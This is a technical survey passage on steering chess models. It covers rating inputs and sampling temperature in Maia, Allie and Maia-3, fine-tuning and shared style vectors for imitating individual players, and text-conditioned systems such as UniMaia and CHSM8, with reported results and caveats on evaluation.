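A model that plays legal moves may still play badly. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model of Mészáros and colleagues came third at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. On Lichess, however, its ratings were similar, at 1550 for standard chess and 1571 for Chess960. They suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns, which help less in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in both games. Any measure of how well the model adapts to Chess960 therefore depends on its opponents.

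Puzzle scores can mislead in a similar way. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained small models only on positions and their best moves. The best one, with 25 million parameters, solved 84.6% of the positions in a set of checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT, solved 27.9%. A model trained almost entirely on puzzles can evidently do very well on them, but its score is little evidence of how it would play a whole game.

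Tang also trained a model on engine games alone. It found the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions and a legal move in 28.3%. Tang attributes these low scores mainly to the type of position in the training data. The comparison with the puzzle-trained model is weak, because that model had 13.3 million training positions, while this one had only 54,681, repeated thousands of times.

Tang also tested the effect of telling ChessGPT how good the position was. Its developers had reported that this hint raised accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but on a different set of puzzles, Tang measured a rise from 27.9% to only 30.5%. The same hint raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% in one general language model of similar size and lowered it from 19.3% to 3.1% in another. A result found with one prompt wording may not hold for another.

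If a steered model plays badly in unfamiliar positions, the cause may be the positions rather than the intervention. A researcher can check this by saving those positions and running the unsteered model on them.

### Baselines to run before claiming success

- The unsteered model, on the same positions or openings. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, Maia-2 at its lowest ratings found the best move in 14.4% of positions without any intervention.
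- A random intervention of the same kind. When Jiao and colleagues amplified activation patterns linked to the relevant chess concept, the figure rose to 42.7%. Randomly chosen patterns gave 16.3%, so very little of the gain came from merely disturbing the network.
- A wrong instruction in the same wording. In Badanin's test on top players, naming the right player gave 56.2% move matching, naming another top player 55.0%, and no prompt 54.7%. Only 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained depended on the name being right.

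## Setting playing strength through a rating input or sampling temperature

The easiest way to steer a chess model is to change the player rating it receives along with the position. A user who wants weaker play enters 1200 instead of 2000, without changing the model's weights. This works only if the training games came with the players' ratings, so that the model could learn how moves vary with rating. Adjusting the sampling temperature is also easy and needs no ratings. It changes how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities.

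### Three ways to supply a rating

The original Maia has no rating input. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from a single rating level, and the user sets the strength by choosing one of them. Each network predicts moves most accurately for players close to its own level. Maia 1100 reaches its highest accuracy on 1200-rated players (50.8%) and Maia 1900 on 1900-rated players (52.9%), while Maia 1900 predicts only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

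Weakening an engine does not make it play more like a weak human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, and every version still matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. The strongest version was the best predictor of even a fairly weak player's moves.

Maia-2 replaces the nine networks with one. It sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and training gives each band its own vector. These vectors act on attention. In an attention head, each token produces a "query" and a "key", and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Tang and colleagues add a term for the two players' ratings to every query:

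$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W$$

Here $e_a$ is the vector for the player to move, $e_o$ is the opponent's, $\oplus$ concatenates them, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The same board can therefore produce different attention patterns for a beginner and an expert. Changing the rating of the player to move alters Maia-2's preferred move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating alters it in at most 6%.

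Using a separate vector for each rating band lets Maia-2 learn any relationship between rating and play, including abrupt changes. But it can't distinguish between ratings within a band, so a request for 2400 gives the same result as a request for 2000.

Maia-3 accepts any number. Training produces only two rating vectors, a "weak" one for a rating of 0 and a "strong" one for 5000, and Monroe and colleagues mix them in proportion to the rating $k$:

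$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

For a rating of 1000, $\gamma$ is 0.8, so the input is 80% weak and 20% strong. For 2000, the input is 60% weak and 40% strong. The mix changes linearly with the rating, shifting 2 percentage points from weak to strong for every extra 100 rating points.

Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000, which corresponds to values of $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.4, so the training data includes no players rated 0 or 5000. The formula accepts a rating of 4500, but the model has had no examples from which to learn how a player with that rating would play.

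Monroe and colleagues took the idea from Allie, which uses 500 and 3000 as its endpoints. Zhang and colleagues had considered a separate token for every rating, but each token would have appeared in few training games, and the input would not have indicated that ratings of 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same.

### Requested and actual strength

A model can respond to its rating input and still play at the wrong level. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. In most versions, they set the rating input to the opponent's own rating, so a well-calibrated model should have scored about 50% against everyone. For each 200-point range of opponent ratings, they compared the rating implied by the model's results with the opponents' average rating.

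| Version | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, moves sampled from its policy | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with human-timed search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

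Without search, Allie roughly matched opponents rated up to about 2100, but it scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Zhang and colleagues observed that it lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. This is likely because strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a single pass through the network can't fully reproduce the results of that calculation.

Search makes up for much of this shortfall. The program explores possible continuations, using Allie's move probabilities to decide which to try and its prediction of the winner to judge them. In the human-timed version, the number of continuations is proportional to the time Allie predicts a person would spend on the move. Both search versions explore an average of 50 continuations per move, so the human-timed version does better because of how it distributes them among positions. Search also raised performance against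 1100-rated players, for whom Allie was already slightly too strong.

The move-matching rate alone would not have revealed most of this difference. It was 55.7% without search and 55.9% with human-timed search, although the two versions' performance against 2500-rated players differed by almost 400 points. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3's advantage over earlier models without search in predicting moves is largest for very strong players, at up to 5 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Maia-3 set to 2500 would get results like a 2500-rated player's.

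Stockfish's own rating setting has a similar problem. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study that used chess engines to test AI coding agents, raising the setting from 1800 to 2200 added about 300 points of actual strength, while raising it from 2400 to 2600 added only about 100.

### Sampling temperature

A model gives every move a probability, and a program still has to choose one. It can draw a move at random according to those probabilities, always take the most probable one, or do something in between. Temperature, written $\tau$, controls this choice by dividing the logits before the softmax:

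$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always plays the most probable move.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) showed that a low temperature can make a model stronger than every player whose games it was trained on. Suppose two players each find the only good move in a position 40% of the time. Otherwise, the first plays bad move A and the second plays bad move B. A model trained equally on both assigns a probability of 40% to the good move and 30% to each bad move. At a temperature of 1, it does no better than either player, but near zero it almost always plays the good move. This works like a majority vote, in which individual errors cancel.

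The model can't gain this advantage at a temperature of 1 if all $k$ players contribute equally in every position. Its expected result $R$ is then the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

At a low enough temperature, the model outperforms the best player in its training data if and only if it would do so by always choosing its top move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that it does in two simplified cases. In one, the data comes from a single player who usually chooses correctly but sometimes moves at random. In the other, each player is expert in one kind of position and plays randomly elsewhere. Both proofs assume unlimited data and errors spread over many moves. If most players instead make the same mistake in a position, a low temperature makes the model repeat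 it every time.

To test the theory, they trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games without showing them the players' ratings. Each model's training data excluded players above a different rating: 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

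Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the players' choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. This fits their explanation, but such positions come mainly from openings and endgames. With only three models, other explanations are also possible, such as a limit on how well a network of this size can play from the move text alone.

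Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that Stockfish ranked first rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

Temperature has a smaller effect when the model already receives a high rating. In the Lichess games, Allie with its rating set to 2500 performed at 2136 against 2500-rated players when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played its top move. Human-timed search added about three times as much as that 124-point gain.

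A temperature of 1 is the natural choice for imitating people at a given level. At a lower temperature, a model set to 1200 plays the most common moves of 1200-rated players more often than they do, so it avoids many of the mistakes that keep them at 1200. A temperature above 1 weakens the model, but it does so by giving more probability to moves that hardly anyone plays.

### What the rating changes inside Maia-3

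In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), David Litman traced the rating's effects through the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed.

If $m_\ell$ is the total change caused by removing the heads of layer $\ell$ one by one, the average depth of the heads that matter is

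$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Litman started with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, and counted only those that attack the king and queen. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, $D$ rose by 0.52 layers for forks by pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. Shuffling the rating labels 1,000 times did not produce shifts of this size.

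Moving the rating input in equal steps along a straight line doesn't change the model's computation at a constant rate. More than half of the shift for knight forks occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100.

Every type of move Litman tested shifted deeper, including quiet moves with no threat. To find out which types shifted more, Litman subtracted the shift of the model's best other move in the same position. Knight forks had the largest excess, at 0.51 layers. Smothered mates, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, had an excess of 0.30, and sacrifices had almost none.

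The excess shift did not grow with solution length. It was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping error ranges. Litman concludes that difficulty does not predict the shift, but solution length is a rough measure of difficulty. Ratings based on how often people fail each puzzle would test this better.

Two controls test whether the shift reflects the model's greater confidence in a fork at higher ratings instead of skill. The best alternative to the fork became less probable as the rating rose, but its average depth still increased by 0.22 to 0.29 layers. Blunders also became less probable, and their average depth increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers.

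The shift might also be an artefact of removing heads. Litman therefore used a "logit lens", which leaves the heads in place and applies the model's final output map to the residual stream at earlier points in the network. The point where a fork's logit first passed 75% of its final value also moved later as the rating rose, with few exceptions. However, this method detects only information that can already be decoded with the output map.

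A higher rating seems to add more specialised computation in later layers while leaving early processing much the same. One attention head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and together account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The layer 5 head links squares a knight's move apart. Litman's account of what these heads compute is tentative because it rests on attention maps from a single position.

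The best layer to edit in activation steering may therefore depend on the rating. The study doesn't establish whether a model given a low rating still has knowledge of stronger play that it doesn't use. Jiao and colleagues tested this in Maia-2.

### Behaviour outside the reach of a rating

A rating input can change only behaviour that varied with rating in the training data. If 1200-rated and 2000-rated players castled queenside equally often in similar positions, changing the rating input would have no systematic effect on how often the model castles queenside. Behaviours that do vary with rating change together, so a user can't raise the rating to get better knight forks while keeping a beginner's openings. A model trained without ratings, such as Chess-GPT, has no such input, although Karvonen could change its strength by adding a skill vector to its activations.

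The same rating setting also does not represent the same strength in every model, because Allie and Maia-3 learned from blitz ratings and Maia-2 from rapid ratings.

Even a perfectly calibrated rating input describes a group of players, who often choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that play at low and intermediate levels is too inconsistent for any model to predict more than around 50% of moves correctly. A model set to 1800 can reproduce the range of moves that 1800-rated players choose, but the rating doesn't specify which of those players it should resemble.

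## Fine-tuning a model to play like a particular person

To imitate one player rather than typical players at a given rating, a model needs that player's own games. The simplest approach is to take a model that already predicts human moves and continue training it on those games.

### One model per player

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a separate model for each of 400 Lichess players with at least 20,000 games. They started each model from the original Maia network for 1900-rated players and updated all of its weights. Freezing some of the layers made the results worse. Starting from the network closest to the player's own rating made little difference. On moves after the first 10 plies, the personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their players' moves than the best Maia network for each player.

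In a wider test, the gain depended heavily on how many games a player had:

| Games by the player | Moves matched by the nearest Maia | Moves matched by the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the model worse, probably because it memorised chance patterns in a small dataset. Fine-tuning on more games helped. Memorised openings don't explain the gain, because the personal models were still ahead by ply 30, when only 0.02% of the positions had appeared in the training data. They were also better at predicting their players' blunders.

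McIlroy-Young and colleagues correctly identified players from 100 games 98% of the time by checking which of the 400 models predicted the most moves. Each model predicts little more than half of its own player's moves, but a lead of a few percentage points is enough to identify the player. Over 3,000 moves, a five-point lead amounts to 150 extra correct predictions, while chance typically shifts a model's count by only about 27.

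The main drawback is the computing time and storage required. A personal model takes about 20 minutes to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training one for each of 47,864 players would take about 16,000 GPU-hours and require storing a full copy of the network for each player.

### LoRA and shared adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train. It leaves a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a small correction to it:

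$$h = (W_0 + AB^\top)\,x$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ and $B$ each have $d$ rows but only $r$ columns. For $d = 768$ and $r = 16$, $W_0$ has 589,824 entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 24,576, or about 4% as many. However, the correction can change the output in at most 16 independent directions.

Badanin compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the games of grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The base model matched 54.1% of Nakamura's moves, full fine-tuning raised this to 57.2%, and LoRA with $r = 16$ reached 56.8%. Both methods lowered the model's rating by about 40 points. A larger adapter with more training lowered it by about 145 points.

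A separate adapter for each player would still mean thousands of adapters, and a player with few games would gain nothing from the games of similar players. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* solves both problems by sharing adapters. Each adapted layer has 32 of them, and every player $p$ gets their own mixture:

$$A^{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \alpha_i A_i, \qquad B^{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} \alpha_i B_i, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(z_p)$$

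The design also divides the adapter matrices into eight blocks, called heads, and each head has its own mixture. Each player's style vector $z_p$ therefore has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. The same vector controls all 24 adapted layers. The vectors for all 47,864 players contain about 12.3 million numbers in total, fewer than the 15.7 million weights in one copy of the base model. The shared adapters add another 5 million.

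The study's chess results come from a convolutional network, an enlarged version of the original Maia, rather than a transformer. Its transformer plays Rocket League, a video game in which players drive cars to play football. Style vectors for 2,000 players raised the share of actions the transformer predicted correctly from 53.1% to 56.1%, so the method does work in a transformer.

In chess, the style vectors raised average move matching from 54.4% to 59.0% across the 47,864 players. Accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of individual fine-tuning over a wide range of games per player. Training took 12 to 13 GPU-seconds per player, about 1% of the 20 GPU-minutes needed for individual fine-tuning. The base model has no rating input, so some of the gain probably comes from learning how strong each player is, which a model such as Maia-3 would get from the rating.

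To add a new player, the researchers freeze the adapters as well and train only the 256 numbers. Comparing style vectors identified the right person 87.6% of the time for 10,000 players whose games were not used to train the adapters, versus 94.4% for players whose games were.

### Adding and averaging style vectors

All style vectors refer to the same adapters, so researchers can do arithmetic with them. A new vector trained on two players' combined games closely resembled the average of the players' individual vectors.

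To push a player's style toward an attribute such as king danger, the procedure is:

1. Take the king-danger score from every player's style profile, which comes from Stockfish's scoring functions.
2. Select the players who score more than two standard deviations above the mean.
3. Average their style vectors.
4. Subtract the average style vector of the whole population. The result is the style delta vector, $\Delta$.
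5. Add $\Delta$ to the style vector of any player.

The researchers tested this on 2,000 randomly chosen players, once for king danger and once for use of the bishop pair. Steering moved each attribute in the intended direction and had what they describe as a modest effect on the others. Some spillover is expected because $\Delta$ contains everything the selected players have in common. If players who create king danger also tend to neglect their pawns, the vector will include both habits. The researchers used the same scoring functions to select the players and judge the result, so the test doesn't show whether a human opponent would find the steered player more aggressive.

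The vectors also carry playing strength. For 100 pairs of a weaker player $w$ and a stronger player $s$, the researchers moved gradually from one vector to the other:

$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,z_w + \lambda\,z_s, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

At each step, the blended player played 1,000 games against the stronger one. Its win rate rose roughly linearly and ended near 50%, as expected when both players use the same vector.

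Adding $\Delta$ looks like activation steering, but it changes the weights the model uses. Because of the softmax, adding $\Delta_i$ multiplies adapter $i$'s share of the mixture by $e^{\Delta_i}$ before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. Adding 0.7 about doubles an adapter's share relative to the others, which matters a lot for a player who already relies on that adapter and very little for one who hardly uses it.

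The effect also depends on the position. Changing the mixed correction from $\Delta W$ to $\Delta W'$ changes the layer's output by $(\Delta W' - \Delta W)\,x$, which varies with the input $x$, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations in every position. But style vectors require adapters that have first been trained on many players, while a researcher can add a steering vector without retraining the model.

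### Learning a player from 20 games

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played the 5,000 games that individual fine-tuning needs. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Maia4All, that needs about 20 games.

Tang and colleagues build on Maia-2 and its rating-band vectors. In the first stage, they choose very active players, called prototypes, from every band and give each a separate vector. They train these vectors together with the rest of the network, which teaches the network to respond to differences between individuals.

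The second stage freezes the network and fits one vector to a new player. A second transformer estimates which prototypes the player's moves resemble. The new vector starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes, and training on the player's games then adjusts it.

The table shows move matching for 110 players who were not prototypes, without the first 10 plies:

| Method | About 20 games | About 500 games |
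|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 with the player's rating | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Second stage only, starting from the rating's vector | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Both stages, starting from the rating's vector | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Both stages, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Before any fitting to the player's games, the average of similar prototypes scored 51.7%, hardly better than Maia-2. Most of the gain therefore comes from the final adjustment, although that adjustment works much better after the first stage. Training the whole network gave slightly worse results than training the vector alone with 20 games (53.0%) and slightly better results with 500 games (54.0%).

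*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) can improve predictions slightly with even less data. It keeps Maia-3 frozen and adjusts the scores of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, using engine evaluations and a 32-number vector for each player. For new players, the vector began to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games.

### Why grandmasters are harder to imitate

Badanin fine-tuned 14 models on elite players, ten current and four historical. The models started from a version of CHSM8 further trained on 26 million games, each with at least one player rated 2200 or higher. That version already predicted strong players' moves well, so any gain from fine-tuning should better reflect the individual's play.

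Fine-tuning mostly produced small gains in move matching, which rose by 3.2 percentage points for Nakamura, 2.9 for Vincent Keymer and 2.4 for Anatoly Karpov. Seven players' models gained less than one point, and Bobby Fischer's lost half a point. Only Nakamura's model became measurably weaker, rated 1850 compared with 1890 for the base model. A single model prompted to play like a named player came within about one percentage point of the models fine-tuned on current players.

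Badanin concludes that the fine-tunes mostly failed because each player had too few games. Fischer did have only 660 training games, but the amount of data doesn't explain the differences between players. Alireza Firouzja's model gained only 0.4 points from about 20,000 games, while Karpov's gained 2.4 from 3,128. In the earlier study, the models of amateurs with 5,000 games gained 1.8 points.

A better explanation may be that strong players often agree on the best move, which leaves less individual variation to learn. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also failed to get their usual gains in preliminary tests on grandmasters. Among club players, Carlson found that a personal vector helped more at lower ratings, reducing cross-entropy by 0.28% at 2250–2500 and by 1.39% at 1000–1250.

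Move matching may also be a poor measure of style. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) trained one vector for each of 16 leading twentieth-century players while keeping Maia-2 frozen. Average move matching rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They then compressed each move, together with the boards before and after it, to a point on a 15 × 15 grid, and measured how much the spread of the model's moves over the grid differed from the player's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

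The average distance between a model and its player fell from 0.159 to 0.141 with the personal vectors. Adding a short search reduced it to 0.101, but move matching fell sharply to 26.3%, so the two measures can't both be good guides to imitation here. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the grid. In their baseline, two separate samples of the same player's games were never more than 0.069 apart, while the two most similar players were 0.101 apart. On average, the model with search was therefore about as far from its target as those two players were from each other.

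### Separating style from openings

To find out how much identification depends on favourite openings, McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated their test without the start of each game. The table shows how often they identified the right player among 400, where guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time:

| Games available | All moves | Without the first 10 plies | Without the first 30 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
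| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Openings clearly help identify a player, especially when there are few games, but players' moves are still distinctive after ply 30. The drop in accuracy from removing the first 30 plies overstates the role of openings, because it also leaves fewer moves to compare. However, an opening shapes the positions that follow, so removing those plies doesn't completely remove its influence. The models identified 98.9% of players from blunders alone, slightly more than from all moves, which suggests that people differ more in their mistakes than in their good moves.

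*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter baseline, a simple model that is given only five opening moves from each game. The paper compares it with a transformer that identifies players but can't choose moves. If the simple model identifies a player just as well, the transformer's success is weak evidence that it detects style.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, shows that the method of personalisation affects what a model learns about a player. The study models eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, and withholds every game they played against each other. The personalised models then play those pairings, and Hanna compares 10,000 generated games per pair with 25 to 131 real ones. The measure is total variation distance:

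$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Hanna applies it separately to results (win, draw or loss) and to families of openings, such as the Sicilian Defence.

One method, also used by Sogliuzzo and colleagues, replaces the rating vector with a learned player vector. It reduced the distance for results from 0.164 to 0.150 and for openings from 0.554 to 0.537. The other adjusts the scores of the model's top five moves to fit a player. It had no effect on results but reduced the distance for openings to 0.437.

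Hanna also tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight learned identities to the eight players. Under the second method, the correct assignment gave the closest match in openings. This is good evidence that the model learned which openings belonged to which player, but the same assignment ranked only 8,096th for results. The size of the improvement in openings is less certain. With so few real games, even a perfect model would show a considerable distance, and this expected distance fell by 0.06 after personalisation, which could account for about half of the improvement.

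### Separating style from strength

Fine-tuning a model on a grandmaster's games makes it play better as well as more like that grandmaster. Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned a model separately on the games of ten grandmasters, and all ten versions played more strongly than the original. To separate the two effects, they also trained one model on all ten players' games and others on random portions of that pool. These controls were trained on equally strong play but not on any single player's games.

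In Carlson's design, Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so training should put less information about strength into the personal vector. A linear probe that Carlson trained to predict ratings from the vectors explained only 12% of the variation in rating among club players and 16% among players above 2500. Maia-3's rating input becomes unreliable above about 2600, so the vector may be compensating for that, and Carlson accepts that the gains for grandmasters reflect both style and skill. Starting a new player's vector from similar prototypes, as Maia4All does, gave better early predictions, but the vectors then contained four times as much information about rating.

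A direct test for any of these methods is to replace the player's vector with that of someone who has the same rating and plays the same openings. If the model then predicts the original player's moves after the opening less accurately, that player's vector contains information about them beyond strength and opening choice.

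## Training a model to follow written style instructions

Fine-tuned models and style vectors can imitate only people whose games a researcher has collected. With written instructions, a user can ask for an opening, an early queen trade or an attack without finding a player who does it. But a network trained on moves or board positions has no input for words. Developers have to attach a text encoder, a network that turns words into vectors, and train the chess model to use those vectors without losing its ability to play.

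Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways. UniMaia freezes a strong chess network and trains a side branch that reads the text, while CHSM8 trains the whole move model. Both rely on cross-attention, in which the queries come from the chess network and the keys come from the text. If word $j$ of the text $c$ has the key $k_j$ and passes on the information $v_j$, the output for a chess token $x$ is, leaving out a scaling constant,

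$$\text{attn}(x,c) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q(x)\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q(x)\cdot k_i}}$$

Different squares or moves can therefore draw on different words.

New layers start with random weights, so adding them directly would disrupt a network that already plays well. Both systems therefore multiply the text's contribution by weights that start at zero, so when training begins, the model plays exactly as it did without the text.

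### UniMaia's side branch

The base of *UniMaia* is a 15-layer Leela network with about 210 million parameters. Because Leela learned from self-play, the network's top move matches only 41.3% of human moves in a blitz test. The side branch therefore has to make the network play like people as well as follow written instructions.

The text encoder is ChessGPT, the language model with about 3 billion parameters that Tang tested on puzzles, with small LoRA adapters. It turns the prompt into vectors $e$. Each frozen layer $B_n$ has a trainable counterpart $C_n$ that also attends to the text, and both receive the same input:

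$$h_n = B_n(h_{n-1} + r_{n-1}), \qquad \tilde h_n = C_n(h_{n-1} + r_{n-1},\, e), \qquad r_n = Z_n(\tilde h_n)$$

$Z_n$ is a projection whose weights start at zero, so the correction $r_n$ is zero at first. Training can still change $Z_n$, because the gradient for its weights depends on its input $\tilde h_n$, which is not zero. Once $Z_n$ is no longer zero, training starts to change $C_n$ too.

The text can also change the move scores directly. After the last layer $N$, the logits are

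$$PH(PE(h_N + r_N)) + r_\pi$$

where $PE$ prepares the activations for the frozen policy head $PH$. The correction $r_\pi$ comes from trainable copies of $PE$ and $PH$, with cross-attention to the text between them and another zero-initialised projection at the end.

The developers did not have written instructions for billions of games, so they used templates. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote sample prompts, and a program replaced the details with blanks, which were then filled from each game's Lichess record. Of these templates, 160 describe a game in detail. Another 2,048 read more like requests and often omit information such as the rating or opening, so that the model learns to handle incomplete instructions. A typical one is an instruction to play White as a named player and begin with a particular opening. Lichess records don't include whether someone played cautiously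 or aggressively, so these templates give the model little training in following requests about style.

### What made the side branch work

The developers added one change at a time to a simple design and trained each version on a small sample of games from 2013. Each version's score is its average accuracy on three short tests: following openings, following mixed instructions and predicting human moves.

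| Version, including all earlier changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text enters once, before the first layer | 44.0% |
| Side branch and trainable policy head | 50.8% |
| Different optimiser | 51.9% |
| Simpler LoRA adapters | 52.1% |
| Larger Leela network | 52.6% |
| Training games balanced by time control instead of opening | 54.5% |
| Larger LoRA adapters | 54.6% |

The side branch and new policy head account for 6.8 of the 10.6 points gained. In a separate comparison, the branch alone reached 49.8%, so the policy head added about one point. The smallest steps in the table may be due to chance, since four runs with identical settings scored between 53.9% and 54.5%.

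The side branch has an advantage only when the base weights are frozen. The developers also tried inserting cross-attention into every Leela layer. With the original weights frozen, this version scored only 44.8% and was especially poor at predicting human moves. Training the whole network raised the score to 50.9%, or 51.1% with a new policy head, slightly above the side branch at the same stage of development. A developer willing to change the base weights may therefore not need a side branch.

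Training on chess text helped the encoder more than size did. ChessGPT scored 52.1%, compared with 48.5% for the general language model it was made from. A 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with no special chess training scored 51.4%.

### How well UniMaia follows its prompts

The table shows how often each model's top move matched the human's. Allie and Leela do not receive the text as input, though Allie does receive the players' ratings.

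| Model | Opening named or partly given | Full opening moves given | Mixed instructions | Human blitz moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMaia | 70.9% | 81.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| ChessGPT | 80.0% | 89.6% | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Allie, without search | 61.5% | 61.6% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Frozen Leela network | 50.3% | 50.4% | 39.2% | 41.3% |

In the second column, the prompt contains the moves still to come, so a model can do well by copying them. ChessGPT is better at openings, but UniMaia is much better at everything else. The branch also raised Leela's accuracy on human blitz moves by 14 points, to just below Allie's.

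Most of the text's benefit seems to come from naming the opening. On mixed instructions, UniMaia leads Allie by 2.0 points, but without the first 10 plies Allie is slightly ahead, at 54.9% to 54.6%. On over-the-board tournament games, UniMaia's lead shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.9 without those plies. The comparison isn't exact, because some prompts omit the ratings that Allie receives.

Small changes to a prompt can change which move UniMaia prefers. After 1.e4 c5, its first choice with the prompt "Play the Alapin Sicilian" is c3, the move that defines this opening. With "Open with the Alapin Sicilian", its first choice is Nf3. A likely reason is that about a third of the instruction templates begin with "Play" and none begin with "Open". Adding a full stop to the end of a prompt can also noticeably change the move probabilities.

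Changing the rating written in the prompt also changes the model's policy, mostly smoothly. When the rating is below 600, the lowest in the training games, the model partly returns to stronger play, probably because of the frozen Leela network. Asking for a 1200-rated player changes the model's moves in a sensible direction, but the developers tested only single moves, not complete games, so nobody has shown that it then plays at 1200 strength.

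Freezing the base model reduced the data needed for training, but not the computing time. UniMaia was trained on about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. But its large text encoder limited training to 64 positions per step, and the run took 31.6 days on two GPUs, while Maia-2 took 13 days on two older ones.

### Writing descriptions of 30 million performances

CHSM8 is meant to follow open-ended requests such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". To train it, Badanin selected 30.1 million "sides", each one player's moves in one game, all by players rated at least 2200. For each side, language models wrote five descriptions of how the player had played, ranging from a few words to a long sentence and phrased as instructions a user might type.

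The language model received the moves and a "feature card", a list of facts a program measured from the board. The card included how quickly the player developed their pieces, where they castled, how many sacrifices they made and how strongly they attacked the enemy king. It left out the players' names and the result.

To test the card, Badanin asked another language model to pick which of four games a description matched. It was right 29% of the time when the descriptions were based on the moves alone, compared with 25% for guessing, and 74% of the time when they were based on both the moves and the card. Descriptions based only on the card were true but too similar to one another. The card kept the model writing the descriptions from inventing events, and the moves supplied the details that distinguish one game from another.

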